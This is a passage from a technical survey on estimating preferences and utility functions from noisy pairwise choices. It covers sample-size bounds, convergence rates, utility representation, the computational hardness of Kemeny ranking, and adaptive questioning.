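For example, suppose a person's ideal sweetness is ½ and they choose the better drink with probability ½ + m, where m is the distance between their ideal and the midpoint of the two drinks. A candidate that is wrong by 0.05 misranks about 10% of uniformly drawn pairs and contradicts about an additional 0.5% of choices compared with the true preference. After 4,000 choices, the standard deviation of this difference is also 0.5%. A candidate that is wrong by 0.025 misranks 5% of pairs and contradicts only an additional 0.125% of choices. Reducing the standard deviation to that level takes 32,000 choices, eight times as many.

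For other values of k, comparing √(η/n) with η^(k + 1) in the same way shows that the number of choices needed grows like η^(−(2k + 1)). The table shows the exponent of 1/η in each bound.

| Bound for expected utility | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 3 prizes | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Published, 10 prizes | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| Same theorem, with the angle argument | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Comparing nearby candidates | 1 | 3 | 5 |

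The last two rows differ because the theorem uses a noise standard deviation of order 1/√n for every comparison, even when the two candidates differ on very few pairs.

Chambers and colleagues also remark that their result for expected utility can be rewritten as a rate of n^(−1/d). This does not seem to follow from their bound, which gives a rate of n^(−1/[8(d − 1) + 4k]) when solved for η. The two exponents differ whenever there are two or more prizes. With three prizes and k = 1, for example, the bound gives n^(−1/20), not n^(−1/3). The remark can still be true, because comparing nearby candidates gives a rate of n^(−1/(2k + 1)), which is at least as fast as n^(−1/d) if d is at least 2k + 1. With three prizes, these two rates are the same if k = 1, but if k = 2 the error shrinks only like n^(−1/5) and the remark is false.

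Mukherjee and colleagues extend the cube-root result to cases where the number of attributes p grows with the sample. They assume that two weight vectors disagree on a share of pairs at least proportional to the distance between them, and that pairs with choice probabilities very close to ½ are not too common. The error is then at most of the order of

(p ln(n/p) / n)^(1/3).

If we ignore the logarithm, doubling the number of attributes roughly doubles the number of choices needed for the same accuracy. If the choice probability jumps at the point of indifference, as it does with a fixed margin, the rate for a fixed number of attributes improves to 1/n.

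The slow rate also makes it harder to measure how uncertain an estimate is. Kim and Pollard showed that the error does not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples, so the usual margin of two standard errors is not justified. Manski and Thompson had suggested the bootstrap, which re-estimates the weights on many samples redrawn from the data. As Mukherjee and colleagues note, Jason Abrevaya and Jian Huang showed in 2005 that the standard bootstrap does not work for this estimator. Analysts can use smaller subsamples instead, but the results depend on choosing a suitable subsample size.

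### Which features of the bounds are real

An upper bound may be high because the problem is hard or because the proof is loose. To tell the difference, we need lower bounds, which show that any method needs at least a certain number of choices.

No method can avoid the factor ln(1/δ). For the two people with ideals of 0.25 and 0.35, each choice has a 91% chance of being either a mistake or about a pair on which they agree. So with probability 0.91^n, the data contain nothing that favours the true ideal over the other, and any method fails for at least one of the two people with probability at least half of 0.91^n. This bound falls only exponentially in n, so keeping it below δ requires the number of choices to grow at least in proportion to ln(1/δ).

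The factor r⁻² is necessary only if choices can be arbitrarily close to a coin toss. Without a fixed margin, Massart and Nédélec report upper and lower bounds on the average excess disagreement that are both of order √(V/n), for V between 2 and n, so reducing it to r takes about V/r² choices. This many are needed because P may shatter V pairs that each come up about n/V times. If the person chooses the better option in each pair with a probability only about √(V/n) above ½, the analyst will often misidentify the better option, and answers on the other shattered pairs do not help.

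With a fixed margin h, the number of choices needed is about V/(rh), ignoring a logarithmic factor. In the ideal-point example, r is 0.025, so replacing r⁻² with 1/(rh) reduces that factor from 1,600 to 80. The rest of the difference between 115 million and 549 comes mainly from the constant 144, which has to work for every class and every distribution of questions.

Massart and Nédélec show that the logarithm is also sometimes necessary. It can be removed for some classes, but for classifiers that divide a space of two or more dimensions along a flat boundary, it appears in the lower bound as well as the upper bound. This lower bound is for the least favourable distribution of questions. The example with three prizes had uniform lotteries, and its bound of 1,900 choices did not need a logarithm.

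*Optimal third root asymptotic bounds in the statistical estimation of thresholds* (Merkl and Mohammadi, 2007) gives a cube-root lower bound on the error for a problem that includes the ideal point with k = 1. Each observation is a number between 0 and 1 with one of two labels, and one label is more common below an unknown threshold and the other above it. For drinks, the number is the midpoint of the pair, the label records whether the person chose the sweeter drink, and the threshold is the ideal. If the densities of the two labels are smooth and cross at the threshold with different slopes, no estimator has an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3) for all such distributions. Knowing the distribution approximately does not remove this limit, however close the approximation.

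Merkl and Mohammadi also construct an estimator that improves on the one with the fewest wrong predictions. It starts from a first estimate of the threshold and fits straight lines to the two densities near it. Its error still shrinks like n^(−1/3), but with a smaller constant factor in large samples. The excess share of wrong predictions falls faster, like n^(−2/3), so prediction is easier than recovery in this problem.

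When there are several attributes, Mukherjee and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (p/n)^(1/3), so the dependence on the number of attributes is unavoidable and their upper bound is too high by at most a logarithmic factor. By contrast, the published exponent of 8(d − 1) + 4k for expected utility is purely an artefact of the proof, because the angle argument removes d from the exponent without any new assumption.

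Stronger assumptions allow a faster rate than the cube root. In 1992 Joel Horowitz replaced the jump in the maximum score criterion, where a prediction changes from wrong to right, with a smooth curve. If the distribution of the errors has smoothness of order s, roughly the number of derivatives it has, the rate is n^(−s/(2s + 1)). This is the cube root for s = 1 and n^(−2/5) for s = 2, and it approaches n^(−1/2) as s grows. *Nonregular and Minimax Estimation of Individualized Thresholds in High Dimension* (2019) proves a similar lower bound for problems with many attributes, only a few of which matter.

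*Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the n^(−1/2) rate by replacing the count of correct predictions with a smooth criterion such as the one used in logit. It assumes that the choice probability depends on the attributes only through the true weighted sum, and that, given this sum, the expected value of any other weighted sum is proportional to it. The second assumption holds if the attributes are normally distributed around zero. The errors need not follow the logit formula. Without such conditions, a smooth criterion can converge to the wrong preference, as the Bradley–Terry model did in the example where it ranked b above a.

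Response times can have the same effect. The squared error of Echenique and colleagues' estimator shrinks like 1/n, so the error itself shrinks like n^(−1/2), and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many choices instead of a thousand.

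## From a preference ordering to a utility function

The sample-size bound of Chambers and colleagues concerns the distance between the estimated preference and the true one. Economists usually work instead with a utility function u, which gives every option a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. A preference does not determine a unique utility function, because if u represents it, so does every strictly increasing transformation of u, such as u³ or exp(u).

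Chambers, Echenique and Lambert showed in *Recovering Utility* that if we pick an arbitrary utility function to represent each estimated preference, the utilities can converge to the wrong limit even if every estimated preference is exactly right.

### Utilities that converge to a constant

Suppose a risk-neutral person chooses between lotteries over $0, $50 and $100, and the analyst's estimate is correct at every sample size. Under expected utility, the analyst may multiply the three utilities by any positive number and add any constant. Even if the analyst always rescales the list of utilities to have length 1, step k can still multiply the list (−0.71, 0, 0.71) by 1/k and then add whatever constant brings the length back to 1.

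| Step | $0 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.504 | 0.574 | 0.645 |
| 100 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.584 |
| Limit | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

Every row before the last represents the risk-neutral preference. The limit represents total indifference, and the same construction works whatever the true preference is.

Decision theorists often call a utility function "identified" when it is unique up to certain transformations. For expected utility, any two functions that represent the same preference satisfy w = a + bu with b > 0. This result applies to a single preference that is fully known, so it does not stop b from shrinking to zero along a sequence of estimates, as happens here. The analyst also needs similar preferences to have similar utilities, which depends on how they pick one function for each preference.

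Chambers and colleagues studied preferences over baskets of goods where more is better. They proved in *Preference Identification* that if the estimated preferences converge to the true preference, then any utility function for the true preference is the limit of some sequence of utility functions for the estimates. But the analyst doesn't know the true preference, so this result doesn't tell them which utility functions to pick. They need a rule they can apply to each estimate on its own.

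### Fixing the scale

The remedy in *Recovering Utility* requires the analyst to know in advance that some options are better than others, as with larger amounts of money, and to use those options as the scale.

For lotteries that pay between $0 and $100, we can set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The utility of $50 is then the probability s at which the person is indifferent between $50 for certain and a chance s of $100. As the estimated preferences converge to the true one, the estimated utilities of $50 must converge to its true utility. Suppose instead that the true utility is 0.6 but the estimates approach 0.7. Under each estimated preference, $50 is exactly as good as the estimated chance of $100. By the definition of closed convergence, $50 must then be exactly as good as a 70% chance of $100 under the true preference. But under the true preference, $50 is exactly as good as a 60% chance,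 and a 70% chance is strictly better, which is a contradiction.

The last step relies on knowing that more money is better. Suppose instead that the prizes are trips to Rome, Oslo and Lima, and the analyst gives Rome a utility of 0 and Oslo a utility of 1. If the estimates approach a preference that ranks Rome and Oslo equally and Lima above both, the utility of Lima grows without limit, because the scale fixes the difference between Rome and Oslo at 1 even as it shrinks relative to the difference between Oslo and Lima.

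A second scale is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money that is exactly as good as a given lottery. It also converges whenever the preferences do. For max–min preferences over bets with money prizes, the same approach recovers the utility of money and how the person combines the possible states of the world, so two people with similar preferences have similar sets of probability distributions in mind.

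For baskets of goods, the scale consists of the baskets with equal amounts of every good. The Wald representation gives basket x the utility u(x) for which

x ~ (u(x), …, u(x)).

If a person finds a basket of four apples and one pear as good as a basket of two of each, the first basket has a Wald utility of 2. We could represent this person's preferences by the product of the two quantities, which is 4 for the first basket, or by the sum of their logarithms, which is 1.39, but the Wald utility is 2 either way. It does depend on the units, so it would change if we counted pears in pairs. The name may be a mistake, since Banerjee and Mitra (2018), in *On Wold's approach to representation of preferences*, credit the use of baskets with equal quantities of each good to Wold, not Wald.

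### Utility from noisy choices

*Recovering Utility* also has a theorem for people who make mistakes. The analyst picks the utility function that agrees with the most choices, which is the Kemeny-minimising estimator applied to utilities. The theorem assumes that

- the analyst draws baskets of d goods independently, from a distribution whose density is at least some positive constant everywhere;
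- every preference in P is continuous and locally strict and has a Wald representation;
- the probability of choosing the better basket exceeds ½ by at least some fixed margin, for every pair and every preference in P.

The theorem covers two kinds of preference class. In the Lipschitz case, the set of baskets is convex and compact with a nonempty interior, and the Wald utilities all share one Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep they can be. In the homothetic case, preferences are monotone, and multiplying two baskets by the same positive number never changes their ranking. This case also requires that baskets have a maximum size and that each good make up at least some minimum share of every basket.

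Let the error be a distance between the estimated and true utility functions, such as the largest difference in the utility they give to any basket. The estimated utilities converge to the true ones in probability. If P has VC dimension V, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error after n choices is at most

C × [K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)]^(1/D),

where D = d in the Lipschitz case and D = 2d in the homothetic case. The constants C and K do not depend on the person's preference or on n.

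The expression in brackets shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the bound shrinks like n^(−1/(2D)). Halving the bound therefore takes 2^(2D) times as many choices. With two goods, that is 16 times as many in the Lipschitz case and 256 times as many in the homothetic case. With five goods, it is about a thousand times as many in the Lipschitz case and about a million times as many in the homothetic case.

To see where the exponents come from, suppose basket x is as good as three of each good for Ann but only two of each for Ben. Ann prefers x to a basket with 2.5 of each, and Ben prefers the basket with 2.5 of each to x. They also disagree about all nearby pairs, as with the two balls of lotteries for expected utility. If their utilities for x differ by Δ, the region around each basket has a volume proportional to Δ^d. These pairs therefore come up with a probability of order Δ^(2d), so D = 2d.

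The proof for the Lipschitz case also gives Δ^(2d), but the lemma has Δ^d and is false as stated. Suppose there are two goods, with at most one unit of each, and the true utility is (x₁ + x₂)/2. Suppose a candidate utility is the true utility plus a cone-shaped bump of height h and radius 4h around the basket (¼, ¾), with a slope small enough that more is still better. The candidate is wrong by h at the top of the bump, but it can misrank a pair only if one basket lies under the bump, which has a probability of order h², and the other has nearly the same utility, which adds a factor of order h. The two preferences therefore disagree on a share of pairs of order h³, which is much smaller than h² when h is small.

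The stated rate for the Lipschitz case is still correct up to a logarithm, because the proof makes little use of the fixed margin. With such a margin, Massart and Nédélec's bound implies that the estimate's excess disagreement is typically of order V/n, up to a logarithm, rather than √(V/n). Setting Δ^(2d) equal to V/n gives an error of order (V/n)^(1/(2d)), which is the rate for D = d. The same argument applies to homothetic preferences. With two goods, halving the error should therefore take roughly 16 times as many choices in both the Lipschitz and homothetic cases.

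For small classes, even this is too pessimistic. Suppose the analyst knows that the person's Wald utility is x₁^a x₂^(1−a), but not the value of a. Unless it is a mistake, each choice then shows whether a is above or below some threshold, as with ideal points. The share of pairs on which two people disagree is roughly proportional to the difference between their values of a, so halving the error takes only about twice as many choices when the margin is fixed.

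### Strength of preference

Differences between Wald utilities need not measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose someone prefers juice to coffee and coffee to tea. Utilities of 9, 4 and 1 represent this ranking, with a larger gap between juice and coffee (5) than between coffee and tea (3). Their natural logarithms, 2.20, 1.39 and 0, represent the same ranking, but the larger gap is now between coffee and tea.

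*Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) shows that a preference ordering determines how some utility differences compare, although economists often conclude that it gives no information about them. If coffee ranks between juice and tea, the gap between juice and tea is larger than the gap between juice and coffee under every utility function that represents the ranking, because the first gap contains the second. A gain is also always larger than a loss, because gains are positive differences and losses are negative. The ordering doesn't determine which of two gaps in the same direction is larger if they are consecutive or partly overlap. With four options a, b, c and d, 8 of the 24 strict rankings leave open whether the change from b to a is larger than the change from d to c.

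An analyst could ask people to compare the strengths of their preferences. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) studies people who can say "I prefer a to b more than I prefer c to d" without being able to put numbers on either difference. Such statements are a different kind of data from choices between two options.

Choices between lotteries also provide more information. If a person is indifferent between $50 for certain and a 60% chance of $100, then under expected utility, with utility scaled from 0 for no money to 1 for $100, the first $50 adds 0.6 and the second adds 0.4. The 3:2 ratio between these gains is the same for every expected-utility function that represents the person's preference. But economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether this ratio measures the value of money to the person or only their attitude to risk.

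Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What’s in a u?*, argue that it combines the two. They imagine a second good y that serves as a yardstick. When nothing is uncertain, the person ranks combinations of money m and the yardstick by f(m) + y, so f measures the value of money in units of y. They also assume that the amount of y never affects how the person ranks lotteries over money. Under the usual axioms of expected utility, the utility of money must then be u(m) = g(f(m)), where g is either linear or an exponential function with constant absolute risk aversion α:

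g(z) = (1 − exp(−αz)) / α.

The curvature of f reflects the diminishing value of money, and α reflects the person's attitude to risk itself.

Two people can therefore make identical choices between money lotteries for different reasons. Suppose one person values every dollar equally but dislikes risk, with α = 0.0081. This person is indifferent between $50 and a 60% chance of $100. A second person does not dislike risk itself, but values money according to f(m) = 1 − exp(−0.0081m), so the second $50 is worth only two thirds as much as the first. Both have the same u, up to scale, so an analyst would need to see how they trade money for something else to tell them apart.

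Mistakes can also be evidence of how strong a preference is. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) considers a person who errs less often as the difference in utility grows. The choice frequencies then reveal utility differences as well as a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the difference in utility is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better option. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) credit the philosopher Patrick Suppes with the wider idea that utility can represent differences in preference and still be based on choices.

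The general assumption about mistakes is not enough to infer strength of preference from choice frequencies, and doing so can be misleading. Suppose a person picks $10.01 over $10.00 in 99% of trials, and a trip to Rome over a trip to Oslo in 60%. The Bradley–Terry model gives utility differences of 4.6 and 0.41, which would mean that the extra cent matters 11 times as much as the choice of holiday. The frequencies here mainly reflect how easy the options are to compare. Measuring strength of preference by response times also assumes that easier choices reflect stronger preferences.

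Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, assume a specific error model to make use of the size of the majorities. They add a Gumbel-distributed error to each lottery's expected utility, which gives logit choice probabilities. In their model, the utility of money is increasing and concave, has a bounded slope, and ranges from 0 to 1.

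Fixing the ends of the scale matters here too, because doubling both the utilities and the errors would leave every choice probability unchanged. Chen and Liu estimate the utility function and the size of the errors together by maximum likelihood, which they turn into a convex optimisation problem. They also derive error bounds for finite samples, but these no longer apply if the errors do not follow the assumed distribution. In simulations, adding the restrictions on the shape of utility gave better estimates than using the choices alone.

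### When an ordering is enough

An analyst needs only the ordering to predict a choice or recommend the best available option. For example, every utility function that represents an investor's ranking of lotteries leads to the same best portfolio, although using one makes the calculation easier. The ordering of lotteries and sure amounts also determines how many dollars an insurance customer would pay to avoid a risk.

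Some questions about groups also require only orderings. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This definition doesn't compare the size of one person's gain with another's. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) ask whether a proposed allocation is efficient for some utilities that fit people's past choices. They show that the answer depends only on an incomplete ranking derived from those choices and from convexity, the assumption that people like mixtures.

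An ordering of sure outcomes is not enough to choose under risk. Suppose an analyst knows only that a tenant ranks three flats a ≻ b ≻ c, and must decide whether to accept flat b or take an equal chance of a or c. Under expected utility, b is better if

u(b) − u(c) > u(a) − u(b),

which compares two consecutive gaps, so the ranking leaves the question open. The analyst has to ask the tenant about gambles between flats.

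Decisions that weigh one person's gain against another's loss also require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. If three of five colleagues slightly prefer pizza and the other two can hardly eat it, a majority vote picks pizza. Kahng, Latifian and Shah show that voting rules that use rankings and ignore the strength of preferences can lose significant welfare.

Wald utilities are not comparable in this sense, even though they use the same units for everyone. Suppose a policy moves Ann from a basket she finds as good as two units of each good to one she finds as good as three units of each, and moves Ben from five to 4.5. The sum of their Wald utilities rises by 0.5. Cubing the utilities changes neither person's preferences, but Ann then gains 19 and Ben loses about 34, so the sum falls.

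Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, propose a common unit of utility derived from choices. They take up Francis Edgeworth's 1881 suggestion to measure each person's utility in just noticeable differences, the smallest improvements that the person can detect. If Ann's gain spans ten of these differences and Ben's loss spans four, Ann's gain counts as larger. The analyst can estimate the differences from how reliably each person picks the better option, but whether one person's smallest noticeable improvement should count as much as another's is an ethical question, which the analyst cannot answer from choice data.

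## Computing the estimate and choosing which comparisons to request

The sample sizes given so far assume that the analyst can find the preference in P that contradicts the fewest choices. This is hard when there are many options. A computer can check all 3,628,800 strict rankings of 10 options in seconds, but 20 options have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ strict rankings, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

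Errors from the search add to errors from the data. Suppose sampling error alone could add at most ρ extra expected contradictions, and the search returns a ranking with α more contradictions than the best one for the recorded frequencies. George and Dimitrakakis point out that the total excess is then at most ρ + α.

### Rankings and loops

Draw the options as dots again, with an arrow from x to y if the person chose x over y more often than y over x. Give each arrow a weight equal to the difference between the two numbers. Then

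disagreement count = total minority choices + total weight of the arrows that the ranking reverses.

In the earlier example with 30 choices, the arrows from a to b, b to c and c to a have weights 6, 4 and 2. The ordering abc reverses only the arrow from c to a, so its count is 9 + 2 = 11.

Since no ranking can agree with a loop of arrows, the analyst has to find the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal removes every loop. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem. With m options there are at most m(m − 1)/2 arrows, however many choices the person makes, so the difficulty comes from the number of options rather than the amount of data.

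A computer can find the best ranking without checking every one. The best ranking of any set of options consists of some top option followed by the best ranking of the rest, so the computer can work from small sets up to large ones. For 20 options, it solves about a million small problems, one for each subset. But each extra option doubles the number of subsets, and 60 options have about 10¹⁸.

### The worst case

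John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. A method that always found one in time bounded by a power of m would also solve thousands of other problems for which no such method is known. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that the problem is hard even with four voters. With two voters it is easy, because either voter's ranking is optimal. The three-voter case stayed open for 25 years, until Peters (2026) showed in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that it is hard too. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, which Peters then simplified and formalised in the proof checker Lean.

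The proof starts from another hard problem, splitting the points of a network into a left and a right group so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Peters turns each point into six blocks of options, A to F. Majorities favour the earlier letter, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. The orders ABCDEF and DAEBFC each contradict three of these majorities, so they are equally good, and one can represent "left" and the other "right". Each link becomes two further options, whose majorities against the blocks reduce the number of contradicted majorities by a fixed amount if the link's ends are on different sides. The ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities therefore gives the best split.

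Since all the arrows in this construction have equal weight, the problem is also hard for one person who answers a single question about each pair. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that deciding whether a given ranking is optimal is coNP-complete even with only a few voters, so an analyst can't expect a quick general test of whether a search has found an optimal ranking.

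### Approximate and exact solutions

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007), in *How to Rank with Few Errors*, gave an algorithm that, for any λ > 0, finds a ranking whose expected disagreement count is less than 1 + λ times the minimum. Its running time is polynomial in m but doubly exponential in 1/λ.

The algorithm starts from a rough ranking. Ordering the options by number of wins is good enough, since Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that this never gives more than five times the minimum count if the analyst asks about every pair equally often. The algorithm then moves single options for as long as this lowers the count. Finally, it splits the list at a random point near the middle, treats each part the same way, and compares the result with a ranking from a sampling method whose error is small relative to the number of pairs. That error hardly matters when the minimum count is large.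 When the minimum count is small, the current ranking is already close to the best one, so few options end up on the wrong side of a split, and the single moves have ensured that those few add little to the count.

The guarantee requires roughly the same number of answers for every pair. If some pairs are missing, the comparison graph can have any shape, and even finding an ordering whose number of disagreements with the answers is within 36% of the minimum is NP-hard.

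A ranking with a nearly minimal count may also be far from the true one. Suppose a person errs on 40% of questions, and the analyst asks once about each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 options. The true ranking contradicts about 1,980 answers. A ranking that puts a tenth of the pairs in the wrong order contradicts only about 99 more, an increase of 5%.

Exact methods avoid this problem and often work well in practice. The standard one is an integer programme with a variable for each pair, which is 1 if x ranks above y and 0 otherwise, and constraints that rule out cycles of three options. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, first settle as many pairs as possible by a simpler argument. Write δ(x, y) for the number of choices of x over y minus the number of y over x. Suppose a ranking puts y above x, with a set Z of options between them.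 Moving y to just below x lowers the count by

δ(x, y) − Σ δ(y, z),

and moving x to just above y lowers it by

δ(x, y) − Σ δ(z, x),

where both sums run over the options z in Z. If some weighted average of these two numbers is positive for every possible Z, at least one of the moves is an improvement, so every optimal ranking puts x above y. Each pair that the analyst settles in this way leaves fewer possibilities for Z in the others.

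In Phung and Hamel's example with eight candidates and four voters, the test settles 24 of the 28 pairs, and the other four are exact ties. By combining the test with integer programming, they can solve problems with up to about a thousand candidates. For problems with 40 candidates, *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) reports that the test settled between 76% and 94% of pairs, depending on the number of voters. An approximate method that uses these results came within 3.2% of the minimum with four voters and 0.12% with 20. NP-hardness therefore doesn't prevent computing the estimate for the short lists in most choice experiments.

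### One noisy answer per pair

The hard cases need carefully arranged loops, which random mistakes are unlikely to produce. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, assume that the person has a true ranking and answers one question about each pair. Each answer is right with probability at least ½ + γ, independently of the others. For any β > 0, their algorithm finds a ranking with the minimum disagreement count in time

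m^O((β + 1)/γ⁴),

except with probability m^(−β). They also prove that, with high probability, no option in such a ranking is more than O(log m) places from its true position, and that the displacements of all m options add up to only O(m).

A ranking that reverses d pairs of the true ranking can disagree with as few answers as the true ranking does only if at least half of the answers on those pairs are wrong, which has probability at most exp(−2γ²d). If the person is right 75% of the time (γ = 0.25) and d is 100, this bound is about four in a million. There are many rankings far from the true one, but their number grows more slowly with distance than this bound falls, so it is unlikely that any of them has the fewest disagreements.

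The algorithm adds the options one at a time. After each addition, every option is already within k places of its position in the new best ranking, so the algorithm only has to search over shifts of that size, which takes about m² × 2^(6k) steps. Since k grows only like log m, the running time is polynomial in m. However, for a person who is right 75% of the time, the constants in the proof give an exponent of more than 100 million, so the theorem shows that the problem is tractable in principle but doesn't give a practical method.

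*Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) notes that later versions are much faster but require γ to be above some constant. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives a method that takes about m² log log m steps and also works when the analyst has asked about only a random subset of the pairs. The method assumes that the person errs at the same rate on every pair.

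No algorithm can guarantee recovering the exact ranking from one answer per pair, because a single wrong answer about two neighbours in the true ranking makes the estimate wrong. With ten options and an error rate of 25%, the chance that all nine answers about neighbours are right is 7.5%.

### Linear utility

When utility is a weighted sum of measured attributes, the analyst searches for the best weights instead of the best ranking. If some set of weights agrees with every answer, a linear programme can find it quickly. Another option is the perceptron, which adjusts the weights after each wrong prediction. Echenique and colleagues suggest it for threshold models of choice.

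If the person makes mistakes, there may be no such weights, and the analyst has to minimise the count, which is easy when there are few attributes. For lotteries over three prizes, the possible utility vectors form a circle, and n answers cut it into at most 2n arcs. A computer can go round the circle once, updating the count at each cut, and pick the arc with the lowest count. But with ten prizes, 1,000 answers can divide the possible utility vectors into about 5 × 10¹⁹ regions.

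In 2006 Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved that the general problem is hard even to approximate. Finding weights that agree with 51% of the answers is NP-hard, even when some weights agree with 99% of them. As with rankings, the proof relies on specially constructed data.

Random mistakes at a bounded rate make the problem easier. If the person errs at the same rate below one half on every question, an algorithm that Avrim Blum and colleagues published in 1996 finds nearly optimal weights in polynomial time. In 2019 Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos published an algorithm that allows the error rate to vary between questions, up to some maximum below one half. For any distribution of questions, the share of choices it mispredicts is at most slightly above that maximum. But if a person errs on 1% of most questions and 40% of a few difficult ones, the guarantee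 only limits its mispredictions to about 40% of choices, whereas the true weights mispredict little more than 1%. For well-behaved distributions, such as normally distributed attributes, efficient algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the true weights.

Most analysts avoid the search by replacing the count with a smoother penalty. Let s be the fitted utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. Instead of 1 for every contradiction, the logistic loss charges

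ln(1 + exp(−s)).

This function is convex, so if utility is linear in the weights, a computer can minimise the total by adjusting them step by step without getting stuck at a point that is only locally best. But the function penalises large contradictions more than small ones, so the fitted weights may contradict more answers overall to avoid a few large ones. A contradiction with s = −5 adds 5.0 to the total, nearly four times as much as one with s = −1.

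Ailon uses a support vector machine, which gives each answer a penalty of max(0, 1 − s), where s is the utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The penalty is at least 1 whenever the utilities contradict an answer, so the total penalty is never below the number of disagreements. A low total therefore guarantees few disagreements, but the total can also be high when there are few. Suppose a person chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the ordering abc contradicts one answer and has a total penalty of 3. Three equal utilities also give a total of 3, so minimising the penalty doesn't favour abc over indifference among the three options.

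### Choosing the questions

An analyst who can choose each question in light of earlier answers often needs far fewer answers. Suppose again that a person's ideal sweetness is between ¼ and ¾ and that they pick the better drink 75% of the time. The analyst first offers different pairs of drinks, each with midpoint ½, until one side leads by four choices. This takes about eight answers on average, and the analyst then keeps the half of the range on the leading side, which is the wrong half with probability 1/(1 + 3⁴), or about 1.2%. Two more rounds narrow the range to a width of 0.0625. Its midpoint is then within 0.05 of the ideal with probability above 95%, after about 23 answers on average. With randomly drawn drinks, no method can achieve this accuracy with the same probability from 80 answers.

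The gain is smaller if people err more often when two options are nearly equal, because the most useful questions are then also the noisiest. In the earlier example with a choice probability of ½ + m, where m is the distance between the ideal and the midpoint, it takes about 1/m² answers to determine which side of the midpoint the ideal is on. Reducing the error to η therefore takes about 1/η² well-chosen questions, compared with 1/η³ random ones, ignoring logarithmic factors.

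The earlier calculation for ten items needed 1,485 answers because the analyst asked about every pair equally often. The analyst can instead sort the items by adding them to the ranking one at a time, comparing each new item with the middle of the current list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 25 comparisons. If the analyst repeats each question until one item leads by six, each comparison gives the wrong result at most 0.14% of the time and takes about 12 answers on average. The ranking is then correct with probability above 96%, after an average of at most 300 answers. This assumes that repeated answers are independent, so the analyst should mix the repeats with other questions.

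For long lists, a version of Braverman and Mossel's algorithm needs only about m log m questions, without repeating any, to place every option within O(log m) of its true position. The same number of random questions can't achieve this accuracy. With 1,000 options and 10,000 random comparisons, each option is compared with an average of 20 others, or about one in every 50 places on the list, so the answers can't determine its position to within a few places.

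Ailon assumes nothing about the pattern of mistakes. Each pair has one fixed answer, and the aim is a ranking that contradicts at most 1 + ε times the minimum possible number of answers over all pairs. With pairs drawn at random, getting within μm² contradictions of the minimum takes about (m log m)/μ² questions. Keeping the options within a few places of their positions in the best ranking requires μ of order 1/m, and therefore about m³ log m questions, far more than the number of pairs.

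Ailon's algorithm, adapted from Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's, gets a first ranking from about m log m questions. It then estimates whether moving an option would help by comparing that option with a sample of those it would pass. It splits the list repeatedly, stopping when a part is very short or has many contradictions. Random questions are enough in parts with many contradictions, because a moderate number of extra contradictions is small relative to the minimum. The theorem gives O(ε⁻⁶ m log⁵ m) questions, although the steps in the proof add up to O(ε⁻⁵ m log⁶ m), and both are nearly proportional to m.

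Ailon, Begleiter and Ezra (2011), in *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications*, reduced this to O(ε⁻³ m log⁴ m). Their method starts from a current ranking and requests comparisons of each option with its near neighbours more often than with distant options, because rankings close to the current one differ from it mainly on nearby pairs. It uses the results to estimate how much better or worse every other ranking is than the current one, moves to the ranking with the best estimate, and repeats. Because it never splits the list, it also works when P contains only some rankings, such as those that follow from a weighted sum of attributes. Splitting can fail there, because P may contain no ranking that respects the split.

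These savings appear only in very large problems. If the constant in the improved bound were 1 and ε were 10%, the bound would be below the total number of pairs only for lists of at least about 300 million options. The advantage over random questions also depends on the best ranking having few contradictions. If a person errs on a quarter of all pairs, the best ranking has about m²/8 contradictions, and for a fixed ε, a random sample of order m log m comparisons is enough to find a ranking within a factor of 1 + ε of that minimum.

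George and Dimitrakakis study voters instead of a single person, and ask how many answers an analyst needs to get within ρ of the lowest expected number of contradictions when each pair comes up once. For k options, it is enough to ask

½ × (k(k − 1)/ρ)² × ln(k(k − 1)/δ)

randomly drawn voters about each pair. With four options, ρ = 0.6 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 6,600 answers in total. In their experiments with ten voters, choosing questions adaptively gave no improvement when the analyst could ask the same voter the same question again, and strategies that looked one question ahead often got stuck on the same pairs. When each voter answered a question at most once, adaptive strategies needed clearly fewer answers than asking about all pairs equally.

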